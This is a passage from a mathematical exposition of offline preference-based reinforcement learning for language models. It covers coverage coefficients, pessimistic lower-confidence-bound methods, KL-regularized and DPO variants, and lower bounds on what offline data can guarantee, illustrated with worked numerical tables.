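The left side is the average under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)$ times the error's deviation from its mean for that prompt. The first factor has a mean square of $C^\pi-1$. The one-half appears because the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance. The baseline cancels when we add the comparator's term to the learned policy's.

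Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build the idea into a coefficient that also takes account of the reward class $\mathcal{R}$. Write $\Delta_r(a,b)$ for the true reward gap between two responses minus the gap according to a candidate reward $r$. With both responses in the data drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the coefficient is

$$\sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_r(a,b)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta_r(a,b)^2]}},$$

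or zero if that is negative. It is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi_\infty}$ and can be much smaller, and for $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it is zero. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains every function, its square is exactly $(C^\pi-1)/2$, which is 4.5 for the policy that always gives C.

The data may not cover every pair of responses, even if each response is common. Suppose annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D. Each response makes up a quarter of the data, yet no number of labels would show whether A is better than C. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes this case with a graph whose edges join the compared responses. If the graph is connected, the comparisons can determine all the rewards up to a constant. When $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generates both responses independently, any two responses it can give may be compared,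 so this problem doesn't arise.

### Coverage in feature space

Density ratios treat each response as unrelated to every other, but a reward model generalizes between responses with similar features. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,a)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $\theta$ holds their unknown weights. Their coefficient is

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-v\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-v)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-v)},$$

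where $\Sigma$ is the average of $(\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b))(\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b))^\top$ over the compared pairs. The coefficient is large if the policy moves the average features in a direction in which compared responses seldom differ.

The reference vector $v$ is needed because comparisons provide no information about features that all responses share. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The weight on the first feature cannot be learned, but it does not affect the choice between them. The coefficient for the first response is still infinite with $v=0$, but it is 1 with $v=(1,0)$.

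Now suppose A, B and C have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. The average squared difference in this feature between two responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.9, and the feature's average value is 0.5. With $v$ set to this average, the coefficient for always giving C is $1.5/\sqrt{0.9}=1.58$. Its square is 2.5, compared with 4.5 when the reward could be any function, because comparisons between A and B now provide information about C.

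Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use a measure that works for any reward class. It looks for two candidate rewards that nearly agree on the data but disagree as much as possible about one response:

$$D^2(x,a)=\sup_{g,h\in\mathcal{R}}\frac{(g(x,a)-h(x,a))^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(g-h)^2\big]}.$$

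Its average under $\pi$ measures single-policy coverage, and its maximum over all prompts and responses measures all-policy coverage. This version applies when each response has a numerical rating. Zhao and colleagues use a slightly different version for comparisons.

The table gives each coefficient in the three-response example. The pair coefficient is Zhan and colleagues', squared to put it on the same scale as $C^\pi$. With one feature, it equals Zhu and colleagues' coefficient.

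| Policy | Largest ratio | Average ratio $C^\pi$ | Pair coefficient squared, any reward | Pair coefficient squared, one feature | Average $D^2$, any reward | Average $D^2$, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 3.43 | 1.78 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 5.16 | 2.50 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 9.46 | 8.96 | 3.98 | 2.32 | 9.64 | 5.48 |
| Always C | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 5.71 |

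Restricting the reward class can only lower the pair coefficient and $D^2$, because fewer functions can disagree. $D^2$ is 3 even for the reference policy because it takes the worst disagreement separately for each response before averaging, while the pair coefficient uses one reward function for the whole policy. When any reward is possible, the average $D^2$ is the sum of the density ratios over every prompt and response. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* that, in the worst case, this sum equals the largest ratio times the number of prompts and the number of responses, up to constants, which would make $D^2$ useless for text. But with $d$ linearly independent features, the average $D^2$ under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $d$, however many responses there are.

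Neither $D^2$ nor the largest ratio is always smaller. Zhao and colleagues construct a problem in which every response has its own feature and $D^2$ is larger by a factor proportional to the number of features. They also construct a case in which the largest ratio is larger. Suppose one response is polite, another is correct, and a third is both, with a reward equal to the sum of the other two rewards. Suppose also that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the third response once in a million times and otherwise splits evenly between the first two. For a policy that always gives the third response, the largest ratio is a million, but $D^2$ is only about 4 because ratings of the first two responses are enough to estimate the third's reward.

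Comparisons would not be enough in that example. Comparing the polite response with the correct one shows which quality people value more, but not whether having both is better than having one. The squared pair coefficient is about 500,000, the same as if the reward could be any function. If a response with neither quality also appears in the data as often as each of the first two, comparisons with it show the value of each quality, and the squared coefficient falls to about 4.

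### Long responses

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences in token probabilities compound. If a policy makes every token in a 500-token response 1.1 times as likely as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, the density ratio for the whole response is $1.1^{500}$, or about $5\times10^{20}$.

The average ratio can be far smaller than the largest. Suppose that at each of 500 positions $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ chooses between two tokens with equal probability, and the policy raises the first token's probability to 0.55. The largest ratio is again $5\times10^{20}$, for a response consisting only of first tokens. But the average ratio per position is $0.55\times1.1+0.45\times0.9=1.01$, so $C^\pi=1.01^{500}\approx145$. If the policy instead always chose a token that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gave probability $1/1.1$, the average ratio would equal the largest.

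In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study pre-training using the coverage profile, which is the probability that a response's ratio is at least $N$. This measure ignores the exact size of extreme ratios. In the two-token example, about 3% of the policy's responses have a ratio of 1,000 or more. When the researchers trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence between the data distribution and the final model grew in proportion to response length, but the coverage profile did not.

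Zhan and colleagues prove that measuring coverage one token at a time fails in general when people compare whole responses. Ratios of at most $C$ at each of $H$ steps can multiply to $C^H$ over the sequence. For any $C>1$, there are problems within that per-step limit on which every method's expected shortfall stays above a fixed amount, however many comparisons it has. This happens even when the true reward is the sum of rewards for individual steps.

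These are worst cases over all problems, and a good set of features can make coverage much better. In the two-token example, suppose the reward is proportional to the number of first tokens. The squared pair coefficient is 2.5, compared with 72 for an unrestricted reward. For a policy that always chose the first token, the density ratio would be $2^{500}$, or about $3\times10^{150}$, but the squared pair coefficient would be 250.

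Feature-based coverage is only as reliable as the features. In the earlier example of a reward model that scores answers by length alone, a policy that always gives the worthless padded answers has a squared coefficient of only about 112, although the density ratio for those answers is 100,000.

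## Penalizing uncertain rewards with lower confidence bounds

A plug-in method chooses whichever policy scores highest under its fitted reward, so its guarantee requires data that cover every policy it might choose. The most direct pessimistic remedy subtracts from each fitted reward a penalty for how wrong it might be. The penalty is large where data are scarce, so overestimation alone no longer makes a response rank highest.

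The learner first fits $\hat r$ as usual. It then computes a width $\Gamma(x,a)\ge 0$ for each response, large enough that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat r(x,a)-r^*(x,a)|\le\Gamma(x,a)\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } a.$$

The penalized reward $\underline r=\hat r-\Gamma$ is a lower confidence bound, so it never exceeds the true reward when the condition above holds. The learner outputs the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest average $\underline r$. The condition must hold for all responses at once, because optimization would favour any response whose width was too small.

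### Why the learned policy's error drops out

Write $\underline J(\pi)$ for the average of $\underline r$ under $\pi$. For any comparator $\pi^*$, the decomposition used earlier for the plug-in method becomes

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r^*-\underline r\big]+\big(\underline J(\pi^*)-\underline J(\hat\pi)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\underline r-r^*\big].$$

The middle term cannot be positive because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\underline J$. The last term is the error under the learned policy, and it cannot be positive because $\underline r\le r^*$. Only the comparator's term remains. There, $r^*-\underline r=(r^*-\hat r)+\Gamma\le 2\Gamma$, so

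$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(x,a)\big].$$

The loss is at most twice the average width over the comparator's responses. Widths on other responses do not appear in the bound. If the widths are larger than necessary, the bound still holds but is looser, whereas widths that are too small can make the last term positive again. The argument works for any source of error, but the widths in this section account only for estimation error.

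Suppose annotators rate three responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and the confidence width for each response is one over the square root of its number of ratings.

| Response | Ratings | Estimated reward | Width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Q | 100 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| R | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

A plug-in learner picks R and a pessimistic one picks P. If the intervals are correct, P is worth at least 0.55, while R might be worth only 0.40. The inequality limits the pessimistic learner's loss to 0.20 against a policy that always gives Q and to 1.00 against one that always gives R, but a limit of 1.00 guarantees nothing on this scale. If the estimates are exact, choosing P yields 0.30 less than choosing R. If R had nine ratings with the same average, its lower bound would be 0.57 and the pessimistic learner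 would choose it.

Pessimism maximizes the value the learner can be sure of, which is different from minimizing the largest possible regret. Minimizing the largest regret would favor R, because choosing R gives a regret of at most 0.25, while choosing P could give a regret of 0.45 if R is worth 1.00 and P only 0.55.

The width in this example is too small for a serious guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, ensures that each interval contains the truth only 73% of the time. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* uses

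$$\Gamma(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $A$ is the number of possible responses and $N(a)$ is the number of ratings of response $a$. For three responses and $\delta=0.05$, these widths are 1.55 times as large as those in the table, and P still wins. Because $A$ appears inside a logarithm, even $10^{470}$ possible strings would raise the multiplier only from 1.55 to about 23. But almost every string has a count of zero, so widths for text have to come from features that responses share.

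### Origins in offline reinforcement learning

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proved the inequality for decisions over many steps, where the widths add up along the optimal policy's path. The paper calls the learned policy's error "spurious correlation", because the policy and the errors in the estimates depend on the same data. Its penalty is the exploration bonus of online reinforcement learning with the sign reversed. An online learner adds the width to its estimates so that it tries uncertain actions and learns their value, which an offline learner can't do.

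The comparator's term is harder to avoid. Jin and colleagues show that for any algorithm, there is a linear problem and dataset on which its expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty under the optimal policy. Their upper bound matches this lower bound except for the multiplier that turns the uncertainty into a valid confidence width. That multiplier grows with the number of features and steps.

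*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* connects the widths to coverage. If the comparator always gives one response and that response makes up a fraction $1/C$ of $N$ ratings, it has about $N/C$ ratings. Picking the response with the highest lower bound then loses at most $2\sqrt{C\log(2A/\delta)/N}$ with high probability, once $N$ is large enough compared with $C$. Picking the highest average can do much worse. For any $N\ge500$, there are problems in which it loses nearly 0.3 in expectation even though the best response receives more than 90% of the ratings.

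Lower confidence bounds are not always the best choice with such lopsided data. If the best response supplies 80% of the ratings, a learner that picks the most common response would have an expected loss of at most about $2\times10^{-10}$ with 100 ratings. The pessimistic method turns into this rule when the multiplier on the width is very large, and into the plug-in method when it is very small. With a single prompt, no multiplier is optimal both when the best response dominates the data and when it is rare. With two or more prompts, lower confidence bounds achieve the best possible rate at every level of coverage, up to logarithmic factors.

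### Widths from comparisons

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to human preferences. They use a linear reward, $\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,a)$, with $d$ features, and assume that $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$ and entries that sum to zero. For a language model, $\phi$ would be the network without its last layer. It would stay fixed, and the learner would fit only $\theta$, the weights on top.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ Bradley–Terry comparisons. With $\Sigma$ as in the previous section, write $\Sigma_\lambda=\Sigma+\lambda I$, where a small $\lambda>0$ makes the matrix invertible. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

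$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_\lambda}\le w_n,\qquad w_n=c\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2},$$

where $\|u\|_{M}=\sqrt{u^\top Mu}$, $c$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps.

The proof compares the slope of the log-likelihood at $\theta^*$ with its curvature. The slope is an average of $n$ independent label errors with mean zero, so after scaling by $\Sigma_\lambda$ its size is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. On the same scale, the curvature is at least $\gamma$ in every direction. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore within about $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$ of $\theta^*$, plus a small error from $\lambda$.

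The constant $\gamma$ can be tiny because a label that is nearly certain in advance gives little information about the size of the reward gap. It is about 0.1 if gaps can be as large as 2, and about 0.00005 if they can be as large as 10. In the second case, the formula requires about five million times as many comparisons as in the first for the same width.

The inequality defines an ellipsoid of plausible weights around $\hat\theta$, which is long in directions in which compared responses seldom differ. The learner values each policy by the worst weights in it:

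$$\underline J(\pi)=\min_{\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_{\Sigma_\lambda}\le w_n}\theta^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-v\big)=\hat\theta^\top\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-v\big)-w_n\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-v\big\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}.$$

The second form ignores the separate restrictions on $\theta$ and is an estimate minus a width. The width is the radius of the ellipsoid times the feature-based coverage coefficient from the previous section. Minimizing over a set of rewards also works when the reward class is not linear, but the penalty then usually has no closed form.

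### Why comparisons need a baseline

The baseline $v$ is the reference vector from the previous section. Since $\theta^\top v$ is the same for every policy, subtracting it doesn't change how a single $\theta$ ranks policies. It does change the penalty, which then measures uncertainty about each policy's expected reward relative to the baseline.

In the earlier example, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and comparisons cannot determine the first weight. With $v=0$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the norms in the penalty are 10.05 and 10.00. Both are large, but they nearly cancel when the learner compares the responses, so the learner behaves almost like a plug-in learner. With $v=(1,0)$, the norms are 0.995 and 0, so the penalty reflects only uncertainty about the second weight.

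Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. Xiong and colleagues usually use the average features of an available policy, such as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### The guarantee and an instance where the plug-in policy fails

The three-term argument now goes through with values measured relative to the baseline. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any comparator,

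$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2w_n\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi]-v\big\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}.$$

With a suitable $\lambda$, the bound shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that this bound is close to the best possible. Every method has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ over problems whose coverage coefficient is at most $\Lambda$, for large enough $n$ and a suitable choice of features.

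They show that the plug-in policy has no such guarantee by constructing a problem with four responses and $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the last is between responses 2 and 3. Response 3 is better than response 2 by one unit, but response 2 wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate has the largest first weight that the restrictions on $\theta$ allow. With $B=2$, this is about 1.36, while the true weight is −1.

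The table shows the result of this unlucky label when $n=10{,}000$. It uses $v=0$, a negligible $\lambda$ and a radius of 0.03, which is large enough for the ellipsoid to contain $\theta^*$. The many comparisons between responses 1 and 2 bring the estimate of the second weight to its true value of 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Width | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
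| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The plug-in learner chooses response 1, which is one unit worse than the best response. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 would not help, because the first weight still depends on one label. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the plug-in policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$.

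The pessimistic learner chooses response 4, even though it never appears in the data. Its only nonzero feature is the one that distinguishes response 1 from response 2, so nearly 10,000 comparisons provide information about its value. With fewer comparisons, response 4's width might exceed 0.1, and the learner would choose response 3 and lose 0.1. Whenever the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, the lower bounds for responses 1 and 2 are at most −0.9 and −1, so neither can beat response 3.

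Zhu and colleagues extend the guarantee to annotators who rank $K$ responses at once. Developers often split such a ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. Pessimism also works with a reward estimated from these pairs, but fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently when there are many rankings. For nonlinear rewards, the bound includes an error term that depends on how curved the reward is in its parameters and does not vanish as $n$ grows.

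### Adding the KL cost

Xiong and colleagues keep the linear reward but measure success by the regularized value,

$$J_\beta(\pi)=J(\pi)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

They analyse two algorithms. One gives every response its own penalty and then computes the KL-regularized optimum for the penalized reward:

$$\underline r(x,a)=\hat r(x,a)-w_n\|\phi(x,a)-v\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}},\qquad \hat\pi(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\underline r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

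The other follows Zhu and colleagues in penalizing the policy's average features:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-w_n\big\|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-v\big\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With the penalty on average features, the loss in regularized value is again at most $2w_n\|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi]-v\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}$. With a penalty on each response,

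$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le 2w_n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\|\phi(x,a)-v\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The negative term comes from the middle term of the three-term decomposition. For the unregularized value, the proof shows only that this term is not positive, but for the regularized value it is exactly $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, by the first section's derivation of the regularized optimum. Later work uses this curvature to prove faster rates in the regularized case.

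### Penalties on responses and penalties on policies

By Jensen's inequality, the length of an average vector is at most the average of the lengths:

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi]-v\big\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}\le\mathbb{E}_\pi\|\phi(x,a)-v\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}.$$

Penalizing each response separately lets each have its own worst-case weights, although a single $\theta$ determines all the rewards. For the same radius $w_n$, this therefore always gives a policy a pessimistic value equal to or lower than the one it gets from a single worst-case $\theta$. Suppose one response is a unit above the baseline in some feature and another is a unit below it. An error in that feature's weight then overestimates one reward by exactly as much as it underestimates the other. A policy that gives each response half the time has an average error of zero, but separate penalties still lower its value for both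 errors.

The table gives penalties, in multiples of $w_n$, for the earlier example in which A, B and C have feature values of 0, 1 and 2. The baseline is the reference policy's average of 0.5, and $\lambda$ is negligible.

| Policy | Penalty on average features | Average penalty on each response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.63 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
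| Always C | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The difference disappears for policies that put nearly all their probability on one response. It is largest for the reference policy, which affects what can be guaranteed for each method. If $v$ is the average feature vector of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the comparator, the policy-level bound is zero. The learned policy is then at least as good as the reference policy whenever the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, however poor the data are. Xiong and colleagues prove no such result for penalties on each response.

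A lower value estimate does not always make the policy more cautious. Suppose $\hat\theta=1$, $w_n=0.5$ and $\beta=1$. Penalizing average features reduces the reward per unit of the feature from 1 to 0.47 and gives a policy with a KL divergence of 0.06 from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Penalizing each response separately gives a KL divergence of 0.17. Under these separate penalties, A and B are penalized equally because they are equally far from the baseline. The learner therefore still moves probability from A to B as if their estimated difference were certain.

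Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, similarly objected that penalties at every point can be so severe that the learner never finds a good policy. Their method instead evaluates each policy as a whole, using its lowest value under any value function consistent with the data. For linear problems with few actions, it requires fewer samples than an earlier method that subtracted penalties, by a factor of about $d$.

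Penalties on each response are much easier to use, however. A developer can pass $\underline r$ to PPO as an ordinary reward, whereas the policy-level penalty depends on an average over all prompts and cannot be divided into a fixed score for each response. Xiong and colleagues also derive a version for DPO. Solving the closed form for $\hat r$ and substituting it into the likelihood gives a term for each comparison of

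$$\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_-\mid x)}+\Gamma(x,a_+)-\Gamma(x,a_-)\right).$$

If the preferred response is the more uncertain of the two, the added margin is positive, so the policy needs a smaller gap in log-ratios to fit the same label. If the rejected response is more uncertain, the policy needs a larger gap. The formula takes the widths as given, but for a neural network they have to be approximated.

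With many prompts, the baseline should vary with the prompt. A single $v$ leaves features of the prompt itself in the penalty, and their weights cannot be estimated from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Using the average features of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on each prompt as the baseline removes these prompt features, and the proof still works because any quantity that depends only on the prompt cancels when two policies are compared.

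The advantage of policy-level penalties also depends on the shape of the confidence set. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) studies linear rewards learned from numerical ratings. An ellipsoid needs a radius proportional to $\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, while a box that limits each coordinate of the rescaled error separately needs a radius that depends only logarithmically on $d$. The paper shows that the bound for the box is worse than the ellipsoid's by at most logarithmic factors. When every prompt–response pair has its own feature, the box gives the count-based widths of *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. The penalty on a policy then equals the average penalty on its responses, so the learner loses nothing by penalizing each response separately.

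## Why the guarantees only compete with policies the data covers

The bound for a pessimistic learner includes the uncertainty in the comparator policy's estimated reward, so it is weak when the data barely cover that policy's responses. No algorithm could remove this limitation, because such data are consistent with very different true rewards.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a standard answer with a true reward of 0.5, a poor answer with a true reward of 0, and a novel answer that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never gives. The novel answer's true reward is 1 in one of two possible worlds and 0 in the other.

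The dataset contains only standard and poor answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label probabilities depend only on the difference between their rewards, which is 0.5 in both worlds. Each possible dataset therefore has the same probability in both worlds. Since an offline algorithm learns only from the dataset, it gives the novel answer with the same average probability $q$ in both.

If the novel answer is worth 1, the algorithm falls short of the best policy by at least $(1-q)/2$. If it is worth 0, the shortfall is at least $q/2$. These add up to one half, so

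$$\max\left\{\frac{1-q}{2},\;\frac q2\right\}\ge\frac14.$$

Every algorithm loses at least 0.25 in one of the worlds, however many comparisons it has, so no offline method can be guaranteed to match the best policy overall. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss intrinsic uncertainty and distinguish it from the spurious correlation that pessimism removes.

The argument requires a reward class that contains both worlds. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, the learner could safely choose a response that never appeared in the data, because other comparisons determined the value of its only feature. For decisions over many steps, however, *A Tutorial* (2025) reports that without a coverage assumption, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even under strong assumptions about the function class.

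The limit weakens gradually as the novel answer becomes more common. Suppose each of $N$ numerical ratings is of the novel answer with probability $1/C$. If $N=C$ and $C$ is large, there is about a 37% chance that the answer never appears. With more data it appears about $N/C$ times, so its average rating is typically off by about $\sqrt{C/N}$, and the learner cannot reliably tell whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than the standard answer. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that for $C\ge2$, every method has a worst-case expected loss of at least a constant times $\min\{1,\sqrt{C/N}\}$. Lower confidence bounds achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

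### The guarantee over all comparators

What theorists can prove is that the learned policy is nearly as good as every comparator, less an allowance for how poorly the data cover it:

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\left\{J(\pi)-c\,\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi}{n}}\right\}.$$

Here $c$ depends on the range of the rewards, the size of the policy class and the confidence level. The inequality holds for all comparators at once, so the strongest of the individual guarantees applies.

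The table uses $c=1$ and lists three comparators. The reference policy has value 0.5 and $C=1$, comparator A has value 0.6 and $C=2$, and comparator B has value 0.9 and $C=2{,}000$.

| Comparisons | Promise from the reference policy | Promise from A | Promise from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.56 | below 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

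With 10,000 comparisons, the existence of the better policy B adds nothing to the guarantee. Its promise overtakes A's at about 21,000 comparisons.

Some methods reach this rate only with careful tuning. The method of Huang and colleagues penalizes the chi-squared divergence with a strength $\beta$, and with other constants set to one, its loss is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\pi}{n}}+\beta C^\pi+\frac{1}{\beta n}.$$

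Setting $\beta=1/\sqrt{C^\pi n}$ makes all three terms equal, but this requires choosing a comparator in advance and knowing its coverage. Without that knowledge, the safe choice is $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, which gives a loss of order $C^\pi/\sqrt n$. B's guarantee would then overtake A's only at about 44 million comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that when a class of reward functions defines the policies, some $\beta$ achieves the faster rate for all comparators at once, but they do not know how to find that $\beta$ from data.

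The reference policy is one of the comparators, so a policy trained on 10,000 comparisons is at most 0.01 worse than the reference policy when $c=1$, even if the data cover no better policy.

The learned policy can also be much better than the typical response in the data. Suppose $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives an excellent answer worth 1 with probability 0.1 and answers worth 0 otherwise, so its value is 0.1. A policy that always gives the excellent answer has $C=10$, so with 10,000 comparisons and $c=1$, the learned policy is guaranteed a value of at least 0.97. More generally, drawing 100 responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and having a perfect judge pick the best makes no response more than 100 times as likely as before, so this procedure has a coverage coefficient of at most 100. With the same 10,000 comparisons, the learned policy's value is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the procedure's, even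 though the learned policy uses no judge and draws only one response per prompt.

These gains all come from moving probability among responses that the data cover. The guarantee does not extend to a new kind of response, such as a proof technique that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ never uses, unless the reward class links that response's value to the values of responses that people have compared.

In harder settings, a learner may fail to match even a well-covered comparator. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs multi-step decision problems in which a learner that models only the optimal value function can do worse than such a comparator by a constant amount. Covering a single policy is also not enough in games over general preferences.

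### Whether this is too conservative

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that a pessimistic learner avoids responses that the data barely covers, even when their true value might be high. In the two-world example, the learner always gives the standard answer, so it forgoes 0.5 whenever the novel answer is good. One could object that this caution is a preference rather than a statistical requirement.

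Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the objection a precise form. They study rules that choose the option with the highest value of

$$\text{average rating}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\text{number of ratings}}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero a greedy one and a positive $\alpha$ an optimistic one. For fixed numbers of ratings, all three have the best possible worst-case loss up to logarithmic factors, but they can perform very differently on a given problem. Pessimism does well if the data include many ratings of a good option. If the data include many ratings of every bad option and few of the good ones, pessimism picks a bad option, while optimism picks a good one. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm is within a constant factor of the best on every problem.

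They still find a reason to favour pessimism when there are many options. Suppose a random subset of options has unlimited ratings and the rest have one rating each. With ten options, five of which have unlimited ratings, there is at least a 99.6% probability that the pessimistic rule has a smaller upper bound on its loss than the optimistic rule. In simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism had the lowest actual loss approached 100% as the number of options grew. A language model's heavily rated responses are not a random subset, though, and a reference policy that almost always answered badly would be close to the case that favours optimism.

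The worst-case tie between the rules matters less than it may seem, because no rule has a useful worst-case guarantee for text. The loss in that analysis is of order one over the square root of the smallest number of ratings, and almost every possible string has no ratings. Comparing the learner with each covered policy does separate the rules, because only the pessimistic rule is sure to do nearly as well as any option with many ratings. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) similarly finds pessimism effective for guarantees that depend on the comparator, but leaves open whether it is the best approach to off-policy feedback.

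Another objection to pessimism is Bayesian. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that choosing the response with the highest expected reward given the data minimizes the average loss over the prior, so pessimism can do no better on that criterion. But the expected reward here combines the data with the prior, so this greedy rule can differ greatly from a plug-in method.

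The earlier example with 1,000 worthless rare responses shows how much a Bayesian's choice depends on the prior. The highest estimate among those responses averaged 1.62, while response A was known to be worth 1. If the prior for the rare rewards is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, combining it with the noisy estimates shrinks 1.62 to about 0.06, and the Bayesian correctly chooses A. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the estimate shrinks only to 1.30, and the Bayesian chooses a worthless response.

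The two-world argument is the main reply to both objections. A learner that gives the novel answer gains in one world exactly what it loses in the other, and the comparisons contain no evidence about which world is real. Developers who are 70% confident that the novel answer is good should expect 0.7 from giving it and 0.5 from the standard answer. Giving the novel answer might then be a reasonable bet, but the 70% cannot come from the data.

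### Whether pretrained models cover good responses

The guarantee is less restrictive in practice when $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already often gives good responses. Chen and colleagues study when pre-training produces such a model, focusing on Best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest task reward. They prove that Best-of-$N$ sampling matches the comparator if and only if the model has a good coverage profile, meaning that few of the comparator's responses have a density ratio of $N$ or more.

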